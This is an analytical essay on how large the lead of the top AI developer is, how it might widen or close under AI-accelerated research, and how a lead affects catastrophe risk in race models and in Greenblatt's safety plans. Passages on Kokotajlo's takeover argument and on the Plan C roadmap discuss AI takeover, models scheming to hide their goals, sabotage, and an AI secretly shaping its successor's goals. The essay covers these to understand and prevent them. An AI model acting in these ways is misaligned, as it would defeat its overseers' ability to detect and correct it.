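In mid-2026, Jamie Dborin, a co-founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured the open-weight gap month by month on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since about summer 2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the monthly gaps, and the line reached zero around December 3, 2026.

Dborin did not take this date very seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, and the trend in the average gap was almost flat at just under five months. The gap in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

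Raschka estimated the gap at 93 days in an article published on the day it had been projected to close. Like Dborin, he took an open-weight model's score and looked back to the first closed model that reached it. But he used the Progress Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, and he did not extrapolate. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. A straight line through these figures would predict the next one poorly.

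The change of index does not explain the forecast's failure. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, the scale Dborin had used. It had been only 3 points behind in October, so the forecast was close to succeeding six weeks before its target date but had clearly failed by the date itself.

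Even with one index and one method, the date depends on which models the line passes through. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, another look-back analysis based on the Intelligence Index, puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in mid-2026. The gap fell by 6.4 months in about 18, or 0.36 months per month. A line through those two points reaches zero after a further

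3.4 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9.4 months,

which is spring 2027 instead of December 2026.

Extrapolating in a straight line also means assuming that the last month of the gap is as easy to close as the first. Over those 18 months, open-weight developers covered about 24 months of the closed frontier's progress, but they were following approaches that others had already shown to work, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each, rather than fitting a single long trend. This makes comparisons within an era more meaningful but a line across eras harder to justify.

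### What public models hide

The look-back method uses release dates, but developers have their models before they release them. The true gap is

public gap + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its own back.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had used Kimi K3.1 Pro for 20 days before publishing the weights. The 64-day gap would then become 104 days. If the two periods were reversed, the gap would be 24 days.

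In spring 2026, scores for generally available models may not have shown which company was ahead. Anthropic's best model on general sale, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156.2 on the ECI, behind the best from both OpenAI and Google. But Anthropic had also offered Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity users only. Todd reported a rough outside estimate of 161 for Mythos, which would have put Anthropic first. Second Thoughts notes that only Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos for general work.

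Public leaderboards are little help in comparing unreleased models. A rare hint came in October 2026 with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI released its own AI's refutation on October 26, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

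If one company had been a year ahead in mathematical ability, it could well have solved the problem long before the other, so the near tie is some evidence against a very large private lead. This evidence is limited because it concerns a single problem in a field where computers can check the answers. Either company might have been able to solve the problem months earlier but not tried, or might have spent far more computing power on it than the other. Once researchers suspect that a famous problem has been solved, they also have a good reason to try their own models on it.

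Release decisions can bias the gap between public models in either direction. Axios reports that some US developers were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead, which makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Competition can have the opposite effect by pushing a company to release sooner. Second Thoughts mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.5, in which case its public models were unusually close to its private ones.

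Distillation, in which a follower trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, creates a different problem. The follower's score may be accurate, but it overstates how well the follower would do without the stronger model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress; another is greater efficiency.

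The more followers depend on distillation, the more the gap measures how quickly they can copy the leader's models. If the leader stopped releasing models, followers might slow down. Second Thoughts expects something like this if OpenAI and Anthropic paused. The leader would then have more time for safety work than the public gap implies. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, but it competes with the companies these measures would hurt, so its account of the danger needs independent evidence.

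Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Tuning would produce this pattern, since a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But the private benchmarks may also test skills that open-weight models lack, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

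Most of these effects make the gap between closed and open-weight models look too small, but one makes it look too large. AISI did not spend extra effort getting the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them. Attackers with time and money could get better performance from these models than AISI did.

### Computing capacity as an earlier signal

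Data centers take years to build and are visible from space, so computing capacity could show a coming change in the lead before any benchmark does. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tried to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, and compared it with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

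Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. They excluded one part of the Horinger site because it had too little cooling to hold many AI chips. The four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapor above a cooling tower and signs of turning fans suggested that some of the buildings were running.

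Next, they used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming a chip goes into service four months after its sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in the three buildings already operating. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison. The site therefore had about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

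Horinger has roughly 7% as much as Colossus 2, or about 12% at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

One pair of buildings is a narrow basis for comparing countries, but broader figures also put the United States ahead of China. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, which together would provide about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

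A ratio of 7.2 can be turned into a rough lag. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's total capacity grows at that rate, it needs

ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

to multiply by 7.2. Measured by chips, China is therefore about two years behind, yet its best models are only months behind. Distillation and efficient methods help explain the difference. So do chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which the import figures miss. Capacity still limits how many copies of a model a country can run, and that will matter more if AI does most of the research.

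Capacity is a worse guide to which company will lead. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data center, but its xAI division has not produced a leading model. According to Second Thoughts, SpaceX was handing the older Colossus 1 to Anthropic because xAI couldn't make use of it. Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined but was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the same essay. Satellite images can show a data center's size, but not who rents it or how much of it they use for research.

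### Forecasts of which company will lead

Around the start of 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted which developer would have the best AI at the end of the year. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies on each of five factors.

| Company | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
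| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but FutureSearch chose Anthropic because it considered talent and research automation more important than the rest. Counting those two factors twice puts Anthropic ahead, at 2.1 to Google's 2.3 (lower is better). The forecast thus depended on the belief that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research would outweigh its shortage of chips.

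With a few weeks left in the year, FutureSearch's choice of Anthropic looks right for public models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November and led Raschka's comparison on December 3. This does not confirm the reasoning behind the forecast, because Anthropic already ranked highest for model quality when FutureSearch made it, and a forecaster who expected the leader to stay ahead would have made the same choice.

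The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake American developers on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or the Intelligence Index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 3 points of doing so on the Intelligence Index. The report said first place would not settle the race, but predicted that it would change how governments and customers see China's position. Second Thoughts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep overtaking each other, and that at least one of them would stay in the lead for the next few years.

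## Whether a lead widens or closes as AI speeds up research

A lead of a few months can matter much more, or much less, once AI does a large share of the research. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times faster, and the follower continues at the normal pace. Three months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, but the leader is now 30 months ahead, measured at the old pace.

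The example mainly assumes that the follower has not sped up yet. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that all progress speeds up tenfold. If half of progress comes from software and only that half speeds up tenfold, overall progress becomes 5.5 times faster and the gap is 16.5 months.

The next table shows where the leader and follower stand three months after the leader speeds up tenfold. The look-back lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.

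| What the follower does | Gap in past-rate progress | Look-back lag | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 30 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| Speeds up tenfold on reaching the point where the leader did | 30 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Sped up tenfold on the same day as the leader | 3 months | 9 days | 9 days |

The first two followers look the same on a leaderboard, but one needs ten times as long as the other to catch up. At Anthropic's estimated pace of twice the old rate, the gap in the first two rows would equal only six months of progress at the old rate.

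### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff, where rivals might be expected to stay close behind. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

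He argued from military history that, at several points in the past, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months should be. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. Leaks and spying would not speed up to match, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

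Kokotajlo then asked readers of an online forum for examples of companies or research projects that had been three or more years ahead of serious competitors. One suggested Google, since a rival search engine still gave worse results after more than a decade of trying. Another suggested Xerox's PARC laboratory, which developed much of modern personal computing in the 1970s but lost its advantage in equipment once other companies mass-produced personal computers. A third reader warned that an apparent lead may only show that nobody else is interested, as with NASA's ability to land people on the Moon. These anecdotes show that long leads happen, but not how often.

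Readers of the original argument also questioned whether a 30-year lead is enough. The United States had roughly that lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, and it still failed politically. Christiano repeated his objection that hoarding inventions costs a project income, and added that the project would need this income to buy chips and other companies' private technology. One reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies now do this with their closed models, which weakens Christiano's objection. Christiano agreed that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

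Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to keep its three-year lead.

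He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, like the follower in the table's second row. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance hardly changes and the time between them shrinks. The wind stands for public discoveries that every project can use.

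The corrected argument is only that a project producing a small part of the world's progress will probably see its lead in time shrink during takeoff. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He also imagined a company, probably one already controlled by its own AI, gaining control of a government through lobbying and political activism rather than force.

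### The lead in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. With them, its algorithmic progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI in January 2027, four times as fast in March, and ten times as fast in June.

In July, other American companies release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They are therefore still about six months behind, but OpenBrain has done much more in that time. If each speed-up lasts until the next one, the six months contain

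2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 28 months

of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

The Chinese company in the scenario, DeepCent, gets closer to OpenBrain in calendar time. It is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, after China has stolen the weights of an OpenBrain model. DeepCent's AI makes research ten times faster in August, as OpenBrain's did in June. But by August OpenBrain's AI makes research 25 times faster, and OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power to DeepCent's 10%. With new chip restrictions, the gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten", according to the scenario.

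In the scenario, DeepCent is still two months behind in October. If OpenBrain works at 25 times the old pace throughout August and 50 times throughout September, it makes more algorithmic progress in those two months than it would have made in six years at the old pace. The lead therefore matters far more than it did before, even though it is still two months.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* criticises the scenario for leaving out every competitor but one. A related objection is that the leading American companies are too close, and too much information passes between them, for one to pull away. Researchers change employers despite confidentiality agreements, talk at parties and publish some of their results, and spies pass on secrets. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. One of the scenario's writers has since conceded that the race was closer than he had realised. He still thought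 a lead of a couple of months was a reasonable guess for a few years' time, because unusually close races tend not to stay that close.

The scenario does include such leaks. OpenBrain's staff live with employees of rival companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government then requires security clearances and wiretaps employees, which catches the last Chinese spy. So the disagreement is partly about whether companies can keep secrets as their research becomes more valuable.

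Faster research also makes leaked knowledge go out of date sooner. If a researcher takes a three-month break before changing companies, the former employer makes three months of progress in that time at the normal pace, but 30 months' worth if it works ten times faster. The researcher's ideas could still help a follower that hasn't discovered them yet, but each departure would close less of the gap. And if AI makes most of the discoveries, a departing employee may know only a small part of them.

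### RAND's model of two competing blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND models when one country or bloc's lead over another reinforces itself. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap that keeps growing and that the follower cannot close in time to matter without a large outside shock. The term refers to economic resources, not military control.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

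- T, the gap in technology, or how good each bloc's AI is
- D, the gap in deployment, or how widely each uses AI in its economy
- H, the gap in hardware available to run it.

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity and a doubling turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one. Y is the resulting gap in income. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the yearly changes are

change in T = λ_T × T + β × D

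change in D = λ_D × D + ρ × T

change in H = λ_H × H + μ × Y.

A negative λ means that the gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader or catches up. β measures how much using AI helps to improve it, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, another term (τ) slows deployment, and H replaces D in the first equation.

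When hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge only if λ_T + λ_D is negative and

λ_T × λ_D > β × ρ.

For the gap to close, catching up must therefore outweigh the loop in which use improves AI and better AI increases use. If λ_T is positive, the technology gap grows faster the larger it gets, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The second condition then fails for the values Sytsma considers. But the gap can also grow when λ_T is negative if that loop is strong enough.

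Scarce hardware weakens that loop but creates another, in which higher income buys more hardware and allows more use. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the gap can then grow when

β × μ > λ_T × (λ_H + μ).

Applying both tests to three of Sytsma's illustrative cases shows how much hardware matters. In all three, each gap would close on its own.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λ_T × λ_D | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λ_T × (λ_H + μ) |
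|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 < 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 < 0.015: converges |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: diverges | 0.09 > 0.02: diverges |

In the flywheel case, the equations imply that the gap eventually doubles about once a year with plentiful hardware and once every four and a half years with scarce hardware. A chip shortage therefore slows this leader, but the follower still falls further behind.

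### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen parameters. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Investment | Gap converges | Gap diverges, income ratio below 100 | Gap diverges, income ratio of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
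| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged, because in the equations the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows and the head start affects only its size. Divergence was sometimes mild. Where the income ratio stayed below 100, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

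These percentages depend on the range chosen for λ_T, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ_T evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about 62% of the draws had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold income gap, 96% had a positive λ_T. The loop through income and hardware drove the gap in 80 others, and the loop between technology and deployment did so in two more. A range with fewer positive values would have produced far fewer extreme gaps.

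The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess about the question in dispute. Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up would survive leaks and imitation as a lasting gap. If only a tenth survived, the same calculation would give about 0.21. The model treats catch-up as equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could become large but stable instead of widening forever.

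He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The stronger strategy restricted the leader's chips and supply chains as well as its technological progress. At its highest intensity, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 simulations, but the difference is large. This suggests that a follower needs to know which feedback is driving the gap before deciding how long it can wait.

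The model is only a rough guide to competition between companies. Two companies can sell to the same customers, rent the same chips and hire each other's staff, which could close a gap between them faster than a gap between blocs. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and remains under control.

### Which parameters could be tracked

Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly deployment grows, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much models learn from being used. Public data cover hardware investment best.

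| Parameter | What to track | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| λ_T | Whether the leader's technological advantage grows or shrinks | Partly public, but not for unreleased models |
| β | How much models improve when developers train them on usage data | Mostly companies |
| ρ and λ_D | Growth in use after a better model appears, and how fast rivals match it | Partly public |
| μ | How much AI infrastructure spending rises with income | Mostly public |
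| λ_H | How quickly the follower catches up in chips and data centers | Mostly public |
| τ | Usage limits, waiting times and chip rental prices | Partly public |

Sytsma based the lower limit for μ on actual spending. Cloud infrastructure cost about $410 billion a year in late 2025, a few tenths of a percent of world output. The upper limit, 10%, represents a wartime effort. He had no historical data for β and ρ, so he tried the full range from zero to one. Measuring these two would therefore improve his model most, but companies would have to separate the effect of usage data from everything else that makes a new AI model better.

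### Signs of a widening or closing lead

The car comparison suggests a more direct test, which needs only the pace of each developer:

monthly change in the lead = 1 − (follower's pace now ÷ leader's pace when it was at the same level).

The lead here is the look-back lag, meaning the number of months since OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level. In August, DeepCent works at ten times the old pace. OpenBrain worked at the same pace when it was at that level, so the lead stays the same. If a chip shortage held DeepCent to eight times the old pace, the lead would grow by about six days a month. If copied ideas raised DeepCent's pace to 15 times, the lead would shrink by about 15 days a month.

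The clearest sign of a widening lead would therefore be a follower getting less of a speed-up from equally capable AI. A growing difference in computing power for experiments would also be a sign, as would a leader using its best models internally for longer before release, because this would limit followers' ability to distill them.

Signs of a closing lead include rivals independently making the same discoveries within weeks, and new hires quickly reproducing their former employer's methods. If the leader runs into limits on software improvement, its lead in calendar time could stay the same while the gap in capability shrinks, because each month would bring less progress.

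METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but it assessed only that company, so the finding doesn't show whether Anthropic's lead is widening. The recent drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that at least one rival has sped up too, although OpenAI may only have been catching up. Assessing a second company with METR's methods would show whether Anthropic's rivals are accelerating just as much.

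## What a lead does to the risk: race models and time for safety work

A wide lead could make catastrophe less likely by letting the leader be careful without losing the race. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* on competition with authoritarian states, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety and that a tight race brings the greatest risks. The race model that Armstrong and colleagues first published in 2013 supports part of this claim.

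### How a lead buys safety in the race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

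A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

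Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1. The leader has a capability of 1.6 and the follower 1.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.1, and the follower can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.1. That gives the follower nearly a 10% chance of success, which it prefers to the payoff of zero from the leader's success. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4. Its score is then 1.2, which the follower can't beat even with no precautions, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

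More generally, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the follower has to go down to s − Δ to draw level. Its expected payoff is about s − Δ if it wins that way and s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to compete as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the example raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of disaster to 20%.

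A longer lead lowers the risk, but only until the lead equals the enmity. After that, the leader is already taking every precaution, so another month of lead doesn't lower the risk further.

The model measures a lead in units of the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would take a year, a three-month lead is 0.25 units and a two-year lead is 2. At an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 75% for the three-month lead and zero for the two-year lead. These figures are far too extreme to be forecasts, because the model treats disaster as certain without precautions and impossible with complete ones. But they show why a lead in months means little without an estimate of how many months of safety work a rival could skip.

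### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the one case in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance at

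s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The next table applies the model's equations to four cases.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
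| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

*Probability of disaster*

In the first row, full knowledge of capabilities raises the probability of disaster from zero to 42%. A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains too little from cutting corners to accept the extra risk. When capabilities are public, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead of the follower if the lead is less than 1, which happens in three-quarters of races.

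The left-hand column is hard to apply today because frontier developers know a great deal about their own models. Armstrong and colleagues defended the column in 2013 on the grounds that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities. The effect of also learning about rivals' models is more relevant now, and it varies. The risk rises from 33% to 42% in the first row but falls from 78% to 67% in the last, where enmity is low and ability matters little compared with risk-taking.

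More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a commitment by developers to share extremely large profits. This would make losing the race less bad for a developer, which should have much the same effect as lower enmity.

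### When developers can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of development rounds in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly. If a project takes 24 monthly rounds and skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the careless team finishes in 16 months. A careful team then needs a head start of more than eight months' work to win. But only the careless team loses its gains in a disaster, so the 2019 model fits a product failure better than a catastrophe that kills people everywhere.

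*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. Disaster is possible only while the best system is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

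The result depends on how dangerous racing is, summarised in a single "effective hazard". Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

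Pacing here means that the leader slows or stops while a follower catches up at full speed, and both then keep level with the safety threshold. The leader gives up its whole lead. Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, because each company loses everything in a disaster, whoever caused it.

In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a follower willing to pace gets permanent safety. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. The lead and the hazard are the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectation about the follower differs.

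A lead also does little to reduce the risk once capability is far above the safety threshold. The leader then prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting for safety to catch up. In this model, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, which fits a company that stops training new systems but keeps selling and using the ones it has.

Fudenberg and Koh's finding on information is the opposite of the 2013 result. They assume a company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its model. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build a larger lead before the other notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the same α, β and g, their discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, their equations give a maximum delay about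 seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

The two results differ largely because companies in the newer model can punish a rival for speeding up. The newer model seems closer to the situation today, when developers release AI systems every few months and react to one another. The 2013 model may fit better near the end of a race, if one developer expects to win so decisively that no later round matters. Publishing measurements of the lead could therefore encourage restraint now but weaken it as the race nears its end.

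Both models also assume that decision-makers weigh the danger correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the secrecy that racing encourages makes the disagreement harder to settle.

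### Greenblatt's plans

The race models include safety as a choice but give little detail on what developers would do with more time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much political will exists and how much time it provides. He adds a Plan E for a world where people hardly try to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
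|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1–3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2–9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none | About 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

Ten years would allow a slow, controlled takeoff with heavy investment in safety. Under Plan C, the company has to hand safety research to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, the team tries to get useful research from the AI and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Greenblatt concluded that people should focus on improving Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leadership matter most.

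Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A, the best case. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank, reports that by mid-2026 Greenblatt put the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still at about 45% under Plan D. On these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 58% of the risk instead of 84%. His earlier, lower estimate for Plan A had required a nearly ideal version of the plan.

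These estimates reflect differences in political will as well as time, because the two rise together. Governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also enforce better safeguards. The step from Plan D to Plan C is the most relevant for interpreting a lead, because a company six months ahead could be in either, depending on whether its leadership is willing to use those months for safety work.

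A long delay doesn't require a lead, either. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, the world follows Plan A and puts off superintelligence until 2040. The plan makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leader.

### How a responsible leader could spend a few months

*AI 2040* comes with an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, part of which covers Plan C. It assumes that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

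Before any pause, the company would prepare while its AI is too weak to be a major danger. This stage would last until AI has made research labour about three times as productive. By Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain, Anthropic passed that point in 2026. After the threefold gain, the company would use its AI for as much safety research as it could while guarding against deception and sabotage.

The leading developer would stop raising general capability once its AI could take over both AI development and safety research, provided the AI could be trusted. Greenblatt and Larsen prefer to wait until then to pause because more capable AI can do more safety work per month, and because its failures resemble the ones that matter most. The developer would use most of its lead for this pause.

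During the pause, the company would try to find out whether its models are scheming, meaning that they behave well in tests to hide their real goals. Researchers could study models they have deliberately made deceptive, or try to catch real cases. They would also build tests of whether the AI does honest and competent work on questions whose answers people can't easily check. The most important threat to prevent is an AI that secretly shapes its successor's goals.

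The company would then hand over to the AI before using up its lead, so that the new systems could also proceed carefully. A six-month lead therefore allows a pause of less than six months.

There are reasons to stop earlier. A company with a large lead can pause more than once and stay ahead, and a company that can't control its models may have no safe alternative. If poor security lets rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models, an early slowdown also barely reduces its lead, because the rivals slow down too.

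Greenblatt and Larsen think misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome even of this plan. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly than it assumes, by increasing capability too quickly and handing over to AI by default when people can no longer keep up. They consider a leader that stops, lets others overtake it and gives them its safety research, but they doubt a chief executive would agree.

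### What a lead needs in order to help

A developer can deliberately use its lead for safety work only if it knows it is ahead. That is hard to know when the lead is short, because a rival's unreleased models can make the true gap weeks or months smaller than it appears. A company that believes it is three months ahead, but might be level, can't safely spend all three months on safety work. With a two-year lead, there would be much less doubt about whether it was ahead.

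The leader must also be willing to slow down. When Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026, it made its caution depend partly on its lead, so a wide lead might make it more careful. That autumn, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

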